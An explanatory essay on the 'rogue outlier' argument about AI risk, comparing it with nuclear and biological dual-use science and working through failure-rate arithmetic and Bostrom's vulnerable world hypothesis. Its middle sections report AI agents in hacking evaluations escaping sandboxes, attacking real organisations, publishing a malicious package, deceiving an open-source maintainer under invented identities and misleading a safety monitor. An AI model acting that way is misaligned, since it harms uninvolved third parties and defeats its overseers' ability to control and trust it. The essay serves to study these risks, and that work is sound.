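# Whether a few rogue AI systems could cause disproportionate harm, and what nuclear and biological science did about dangerous outliers

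## The argument that a few rogue systems could decide the outcome

Researchers usually describe the safety of an AI system with averages, such as how often it gives a wrong answer or refuses a dangerous request. The argument about rogue systems is that when many people hold a powerful technology, the worst conduct among them may matter more than the average. A few AI systems, or a few people using them, could then cause harm that the others' good behaviour would not offset.

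The argument predates today's AI. In a lecture reported in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), Martin Rees, an astronomer and then president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, said, "In a global village there will be global village idiots." Given the power that individuals now have through science, he said, "just one could be too many". He included people with the mentality of an arsonist or a computer virus writer, not just fanatics, and he allowed for accidents as well as terrorism.

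### Terms

Seven terms recur in the debate.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | An actor, human or AI, whose aims or conduct differ sharply from those of nearly all others with the same capability | The one pharmacist who poisons prescriptions, when every pharmacist could |
| Misaligned AI | An AI system that pursues something its developers and users did not intend | An assistant told to get an inbox down to zero deletes the unread mail |
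| Malicious use | A person deliberately directs an AI system, which may work exactly as built, to do harm | A fraudster has a chatbot write letters in the style of a bank |
| Rogue AI | An AI system that acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, through misalignment or because someone set it loose | A shopping agent keeps placing orders after its owner has withdrawn permission |
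| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up an AI model; whoever holds them can run copies of it | A music file, which anyone who has it can play on any number of devices |
| Instance | One running copy of a model; thousands may run at once from the same weights | Two customers who use an airline's chatbot at the same moment reach two instances |
| Dual-use | Usable both for good and for serious harm | Fertiliser that feeds crops and can also go into a bomb |

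Writers differ most over the word "rogue". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, reserves "potentially rogue AI" for an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, so the shopping agent would not qualify. The wider meaning in the table covers small cases, and at least one real one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) treats this as an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", because no human knew of it or approved it. Although the agents acted without authority, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay from Cybernetic Forests, rejects the word altogether and complains of breathless headlines.

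AI systems can also be dual-use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 took an existing system that designed non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, though generating a list of molecules is a long way from making any of them.

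### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument has four steps, each of which someone could reject while accepting the others:

1. Some AI systems, or some of the people who use them, will have destructive aims.
2. One such system or person can do great damage.
3. It can gain numbers or resources, such as copies of itself, money, computers or human helpers.
4. The rest, human and AI, cannot stop it in time.

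Conclusion: a few can determine the outcome, however well the others behave.

The first premise is not enough on its own, because a group with an extreme aim may lack the means to achieve it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, but its means fell far short of that aim. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and injured thousands.

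The first two premises must also be true of the same actor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, notes that people with the ability to do great harm may even be less likely to have the motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose, while the angry loner who would like to release one lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner that skill. He considers the best objection to be that most such people are erratic and may lack the patience for a project of many months, even with an AI guiding them. He thinks this offers little protection, since a rare motive "only has to materialize once".

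The third premise matters more in some scenarios than in others. An attacker who releases a contagious pathogen needs no followers, because the pathogen multiplies on its own. An AI system that seeks lasting control over people who want to switch it off needs far more than one computer. The fourth premise depends on timing, since a defence that takes a year to work can't stop an attack that is over in a week.

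The conclusion says "can", and the argument in this form gives no odds. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to put odds on a close relative of it. He asks readers to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
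- C: given A, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true. With the illustrative values PA = 0.5, PB = 0.6, PC = 0.5 and PD = 0.9, the middle factor is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%. If a malicious user is certain to appear (PB = 1), the risk rises only to 5%. If PB stays at 0.6 but confidence in the defences (PD) falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the risk rises to 20%. Once an outlier is fairly likely, greater certainty that one will exist adds little to the risk, which then depends almost entirely on how powerful the technology is and how well the defences hold.

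Bengio's formula is approximate, as he says. It treats B and C as independent, but people careless enough to allow one would probably allow the other, in which case the middle factor is too high. It also has no separate term for the third premise, so a reader filling in the poll has to include a system's ability to spread in the estimate of D, and could easily forget to.

### Harms that average out and harms that the worst case sets

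Suppose a company has an AI model translate a million sentences of product manuals, and one sentence in 200 comes out wrong, for a total of 5,000 errors. If one instance malfunctions and garbles a whole batch of 100 sentences, the total rises by about 2%, whereas halving the ordinary error rate cuts the total in half. The way to get fewer bad translations is therefore to lower the average error rate, because no single failure can change the total by much.

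One person could start an engineered epidemic, however well everyone else behaves. Suppose a million people use an AI system that is good at biology, and all but one of them use it for coursework and medicine. The remaining person uses it to design a pathogen, then releases it. Better behavior by the other 999,999 would not prevent any of the resulting deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of the virus behind COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe only 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. Safety from this kind of threat depends on the chance that even one person tries, how far the damage can spread, and how fast others respond.

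The same model can be involved in both kinds of harm, so one safety score can be reassuring for one purpose and nearly useless for another. A system that behaves well 99.9% of the time is good enough for translation, but the risk of an epidemic depends on what it does in the remaining 0.1%.

Averaging also depends on failures being more or less independent. A small error shared by thousands of instances can do as much damage as one very large error. For example, a model translating medicine labels into Spanish might leave "once" untranslated in "take once daily", and "once" is the Spanish word for eleven. The model would repeat the mistake on every label with that phrase, in every hospital that used it, and translating other sentences correctly would not reduce the harm.

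### Three cases that people confuse

Talk of "a rogue AI" can refer to any of three situations, and the four premises apply differently to each.

In one case, the outlier is a single instance that misbehaves while other copies of the same model work normally. For example, a bank might run a thousand copies of a coding assistant, one of which starts to copy out passwords after an odd sequence of inputs. The copies share their weights but not their instructions or recent history, and Amodei notes that models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. The other 999 copies could still raise the alarm, and the misbehaving one would have to gain access to more computers on its own.

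In another, all copies of a model misbehave together because the fault lies in the weights they share. The word "few" is then misleading, since one faulty model may have a vast number of instances. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* puts the number of instances one trained model could supply in the hundreds of thousands, and Amodei puts it in the millions for the systems he expects. The third premise then needs almost no further support. The fourth is also easier to satisfy, because the AI systems on guard may be copies of the one that fails. Even guards from a rival company offer less assurance than they seem to, because, as Amodei points out, AI companies broadly share their training techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way". The Hugging Face incident falls somewhere between these two cases. According to Cybernetic Forests, about 95% of the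 agents involved came from one unreleased OpenAI model. That is far more than a lone instance, but it does not show that every copy of the model would have done the same.

The remaining case is a person who misuses a model that is working as intended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that large-scale misuse requires a fairly well aligned system, meaning one that tries to do what its designers or users want, because nobody can carry out a plan with a tool that ignores instructions. Their subject is hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, so making a system less likely to act against its users could also make it more useful to malicious ones. They do not think this trade-off is unavoidable in principle.

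People confuse these cases without noticing. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky remarks that many readers who hear about misaligned AI instinctively picture humans misusing it. Some events do fit two categories. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, instructed to "destroy humanity". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or hack computers. ChaosGPT was following instructions, so it was a case of malicious use, or a joke imitating one. Its makers also meant it to run without supervision, which is one of the two ways an AI system can become rogue.

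### Who presses the argument and who doubts it

Bengio has made the case most persistently, and his simplest scenario needs only a few genocidal people with access to a recipe for a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues, of the Center for AI Safety, write that where many actors have access to a harmful technology, "it only takes one individual" to cause significant devastation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, holds a similar view and wrote the essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). Amodei denies that first principles make misalignment inevitable or even probable, but he thinks a small misaligned fraction of instances could be enough if the available technology favours attackers.

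Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook and its parent company Meta, disputes the first and fourth premises of the argument. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that gives rise to the urge to dominate. This objection to the first premise applies only to the aims of AI systems themselves. When the journalist Billy Perrigo asked him about a human who programs the urge in, LeCun disputed the fourth premise instead, answering that smarter, good AI systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do.

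In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor analyse accidents, misuse and misalignment on the assumption that AI will behave like earlier technologies. They regard this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters worse. A reader who accepts the first two premises could still side with them, because societies have coped before with dangerous people who had dangerous tools.

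### Why nuclear and biological science are the usual comparisons

Nuclear physicists and biologists have already had to ask what one bad actor could do with their work. Both fields are dual-use. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, and a laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine learns things an attacker could use.

Nuclear and biological weapons differ in how many people can get what they need to make them. A nuclear weapon takes rare material, costly equipment and guarded knowledge. Rees said in a newspaper interview, republished by the Cambridge research centre CSER, that nobody can set off an atom bomb in a kitchen, but a person can mount a cyberattack or create a novel virus. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. Bengio sees AI as closer to the biological case, because anyone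 can download software or give a model instructions over the internet in ordinary language, usually without a licence.

The nuclear record also shows that one person can change an outcome for the better. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. Firing the torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, both gave it. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

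AI only partly resembles the nuclear and biological cases. Training a leading model takes scarce, expensive chips, a bottleneck somewhat like the nuclear one. But the trained model's weights are a file, which is easier to copy than a microbe.

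## How many outliers to expect among many AI systems and users

The argument's first premise is that some AI systems or some of their users will have destructive aims. The usual defence is that with enough systems and users, even very unlikely conduct should turn up somewhere. Part of this defence is simple arithmetic, but the rest depends on whether failures share a cause and whether the failures that testers can count involve destructive aims.

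### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose each run of an AI system has a probability p of going badly wrong, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. One run goes well with probability 1 − p, so n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is about 63%. The average is one failure per million runs, but some batches of that size would contain two or three, and 37% would contain none. The chance of at least one failure rises to 95% with three million runs, and a failure is almost certain with ten million.

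Ordinary testing will almost never find a failure that occurs once in a million runs. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If all 1,000 tests go well, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and a model with a rate just under that would still fail nearly 3,000 times in a million runs.

However, the formula predicts outliers only if p is above zero. A model that cannot design a pathogen will not design one no matter how many times it runs.

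### When all the copies share a flaw

Copies of one model have the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably in the rest. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that training has left a flaw that makes every run fail. The expected number of failures over a million runs is still one, because there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million failures. But either every run fails or none does, so the chance of seeing any failure is one in a million, compared with 63% if each run had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing.

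Real flaws probably lie between the extremes, as in the middle row of this table. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cause of failure | Expected failures in a million runs | Chance of at least one | Typical number if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run fails independently, one time in a million | 1 | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| A 10% chance that training left a flaw, which makes one run in 100,000 fail | 1 | 10% | About 10 |
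| A one-in-a-million chance that training left a flaw, which makes every run fail | 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

When AI systems share flaws, incidents are rarer but involve more systems at once. If one failure is enough to cause the harm, as with the release of a pathogen, independent failures are the greater worry because at least one is likely to occur. A takeover that requires thousands of systems to act together is very unlikely to result from independent failures.

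Sharing also gives less protection over time, because each new model a company trains has its own chance of having a flaw. If that chance is 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independently trained models is flawed.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not seen

A safety test typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this difference by getting more information from each test query.

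The usual test asks whether the model's one answer to a query was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when it receives the same query again. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look harmless after one try, yet its elicitation probability is 0.1%. If users send n queries once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

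1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is the earlier formula with a different p for each query.

Much of the risk tends to come from a few queries with very high elicitation probabilities, and a small test may include none of them. The method therefore extrapolates from the worst queries in the test to the worst in a larger set. It relies on a regularity in the extreme tail, where each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by a roughly constant factor.

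In a made-up example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of e^−10 (0.0045%), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of e^−5 (0.67%). The exponent halves when the number of queries rises tenfold, so the forecast is e^−2.5 (8%) for the worst query in 10,000 and 29% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could get this warning from a test in which the model never gave a harmful answer. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values in the test.

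Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts matter because they make a system look safer than it is. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer could also be high even when no single query was especially likely to produce one.

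In a second experiment, more relevant to rogue AI, the researchers gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what it does when given tools and a task.

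They simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test and assumed that later queries would resemble the tested ones. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary growth in use than to a determined attacker, who will change the queries until something works.

### What testers have measured

In recent tests, AI models acted without authorisation far more often than one time in a million. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

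A week later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. Testers had deliberately left the agents with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

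The ten runs make up 8% of the total, but they were unevenly spread across models. Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, had nine in 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%), and the other five models had none in a combined 44. Sol's rate is very uncertain, since one more bad run would have doubled it. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

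After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Each of the six runs was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

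In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped once it identified the company as real.

The review missed an incident because the AI agent searching the records overlooked a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found this fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort a task that it could no longer complete. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same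 four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures how likely Claude is to attack a stranger when it has the opportunity. Most of the 481 million transcripts offered no such opportunity, so the second rate mainly reflects how many transcripts Anthropic searched.

Anthropic built simulations to see what its models do when they have an opportunity to misbehave, and made them a standard part of its testing before release. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. The testers counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. Another set consisted of ordinary programming tasks that the model could complete only by crossing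 the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

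A model's failure rate depends on the task. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the programming tasks, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Mythos 5 stands out so clearly in the hacking exercise that the model itself is the outlier, rather than one unlucky instance of it.

One training decision may be part of the cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one of them practised on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, which it now considers a mistake, so every copy of Mythos 5 lacks the practice.

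Another Anthropic experiment also points to training as a cause. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models in the table attacked, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating on tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

Different tests can even rank the same two models in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document released with the model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol.

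AISI's September results look quite different. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others will install. Because AISI's figure counts completed attacks, a more skilled model could score worse without being more willing to attack. That may explain part of the reversal, but more completed attacks would mean more harm either way.

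### How tests inflate and hide failures

Several features of these tests raise the rates. In a hacking exercise, testers instruct the model to attack something, and here they had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in commercial products. Some of the tasks were impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by exceeding its permitted scope, although AISI notes that agents sometimes exceeded their scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed.

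Anthropic's simulations were even more provocative, because an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, so nobody can convert the 82% for Mythos 5 into a rate for its customers.

Tests can also miss failures. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its results for Astra. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models with a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its checks before release did not reveal the problem.

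Automated monitors can miss things too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when Anthropic ran it on the PyPI incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated, and this misled the monitor. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Tests designed to provoke failures exaggerate how often an ordinary user would meet a known kind of failure, but a blind spot can leave out another kind entirely, so these errors do not simply cancel out.

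### Lapses and plans

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still reject the first premise. The agents in these incidents were overdoing an assigned task, and a lapse of judgement during an exercise is very different from a sustained hostile plan. In July, Anthropic reported no evidence that any of its models had pursued a goal of its own, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

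Its September assessment upheld the first of these findings but revised the second. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted what it saw in ways that justified continuing. In about 1% of its actions during the incident, the model clearly treated what it saw as a sign that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same material to fresh instances of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, those instances classified 79% of it as coming from real systems.

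These lapses persisted during runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The internal research model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions. If whatever kept it going persisted, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

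One agent in AISI's tests proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, but AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

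That was a sustained plan, even though its purpose was to solve a hacking exercise. The sceptic is right about the agents' goals, since investigators have not found an agent in these incidents with a destructive goal of its own. The agents' conduct is less reassuring, because one with a harmless goal still deceived real people for days. No agent has yet appeared that keeps pursuing a goal after its task is over, which a lasting bid for control would require.

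Krueger sees many papers treat lying or cheating in around 1% of cases as a fairly good result, but he has never found a satisfactory argument that such a rate is tolerable. At 1%, a million runs would produce 10,000 failures. His objection puts the burden of proof on those who would deploy the systems, but it does not show that 1% is intolerable. If one failure in 1,000 could do serious harm, and defenders stopped nine out of ten of those, a million runs would lead to one case of serious harm. The incidents so far give little basis for estimating either fraction.

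### People who would destroy at any cost

The case for expecting human outliers does not depend on any theory about the aims of AI systems. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He reasons that human characters and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any act, however ruinous, a small fraction of people will choose it. Even a tiny fraction of a population of billions could be many people. Threats of punishment would do little to deter those who have already accepted that they will suffer.

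Bengio lists what might drive someone to cause a catastrophe: anger at injustice, hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or cults, sociopathy, and psychotic episodes. He says the damage has been limited so far because these conditions are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means. A public recipe for rogue AI would supply the means, since anyone with the skills and hardware could build a system with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. Bengio considers this the fastest route to a rogue AI because it doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding or losing control of a system. He doubts that built-in restrictions would prevent it, because users found ways around ChatGPT's within months.

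The main objection is that people who want mass death are few and usually incompetent. Its strength depends on how many people have both the motive and the ability, and the formula for rare failures applies here too. An estimated 30,000 people can already create new pathogens. If one person in a million wanted to use one for mass murder (a figure chosen only for illustration), and motive and ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.03, and the chance of at least one would be about 3%. If AI extended the ability to three million people and the share with the motive stayed the same, the expected number would be three and the chance about 95%.

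This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Motive is probably rarer among highly trained people, as Amodei argues, which would make the first figure too high. But a cult can bring motive and ability together by recruiting for both. The step to three million is the most doubtful, because many more people can ask an AI system for help with a pathogen than could finish the work with its help.

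## How much damage one person or system can do

Someone who wants to kill millions of people usually has no means of doing it. The argument's second premise is that technology can supply the means to one person or to one AI system acting alone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which also describes the apocalyptic residual, gives the fullest account of how badly that could go.

### The urn of inventions

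Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can un-invent a technology, so no ball goes back in the urn. Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black ball by luck rather than by being especially careful about what they invent.

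In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom's main example imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. If it had banned glass, people could still have found scraps everywhere. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

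The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with the apocalyptic residual at the far end. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

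### When one cheap weapon is enough

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. That would make terrorism much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that time that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

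A rough calculation shows how ease and destructiveness trade off. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. The calculation assumes that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one (Bostrom finds it plausible that the share is higher), that each attacker succeeds once, and that nobody changes their behaviour after the first attack.

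| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion | People who must be able to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 100 million | 12 | 12 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 million |

If a weapon kills a million people in each attack, about one person in seven would have to be able to use it before it devastated civilisation. If it kills 1.2 billion, a million people able to use it would be enough to make the expected number of attacks one.

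Bostrom concludes from this trade-off that shrinking the apocalyptic residual would not help much. Nobody can know in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one willing user or a hundred thousand. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only when the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders, halving the residual cuts the risk by 5% to 10%, the range Bostrom gives.

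### Surveillance and other objections

Each of the usual ways to stop an attacker fails against some possible weapon. Secrecy fails when other scientists rediscover the information. Governments can restrict rare materials but not common ones such as glass and batteries, and punishment does not deter people who expect to die. Bostrom concludes that the only general protection against a cheap weapon of mass destruction is policing good enough to catch anyone who starts to prepare an attack.

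Bostrom illustrates what this would take with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what each wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He adds that a state might have to build it before the weapon appeared, since there could be only hours or days of warning.

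Many readers reject the whole argument for this reason. Bostrom himself warns that despots could use such a system to survive rebellions, that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views, and that a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never permit an alternative. He does not say whether the protection is worth the danger. Critics could add that whoever ran the Panopticon would have power over everyone else, so one outlier among its controllers could do more harm than most of the people being watched. Heavy policing might also radicalise some people and enlarge the group it was meant to stop. Narrower measures, such as vetting the staff of certain laboratories, avoid most of these problems but protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

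The economist Robin Hanson doubts both the premise and the remedy. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", by which he means that policy designed around very unlikely extremes may go badly. These objections do not refute Bostrom's claim, which is conditional and does not say that anyone has drawn a black ball, but they do count against treating it as a description of the present.

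### The statistics of small-group violence

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that death tolls from terrorist attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. It used a database of attacks from 1968 to 2006, of which 10,878 had injured or killed at least one person. Human heights follow a bell curve, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average. The paper calculates that if heights followed a power law with the same average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

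In a power law, the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α, where the exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier. When α is lower, a few attacks account for a larger share of the deaths. Clauset and colleagues fitted this curve to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people and estimated α at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The pattern does not hold for attacks that killed fewer than 12.

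With α rounded to 2.4, the concentration of deaths follows in three steps:

1. The share of these attacks that kill at least x people is (x/12)^−1.4. This equals 1% when x is about 322, so the deadliest 1% are those with 322 deaths or more.
2. In a power law, the average toll above any threshold is the threshold multiplied by (α − 1)/(α − 2), which here is 3.5. Attacks above the cut-off of 12 therefore kill 42 people on average, and those in the deadliest 1% kill about 1,127.
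3. A hundred attacks above the cut-off would kill about 4,200 people in total, and the deadliest one would account for about 1,127 of them, or 27%.

The share falls from 39% to 22% as the exponent rises from 2.26 to 2.50, which are two standard errors below and above the estimate. Deaths in the recorded attacks are similarly concentrated. The database contains 9,101 deadly attacks with an average of 4.35 deaths each, so the 2,749 people killed in New York on 11 September 2001 make up about 7% of all the deaths.

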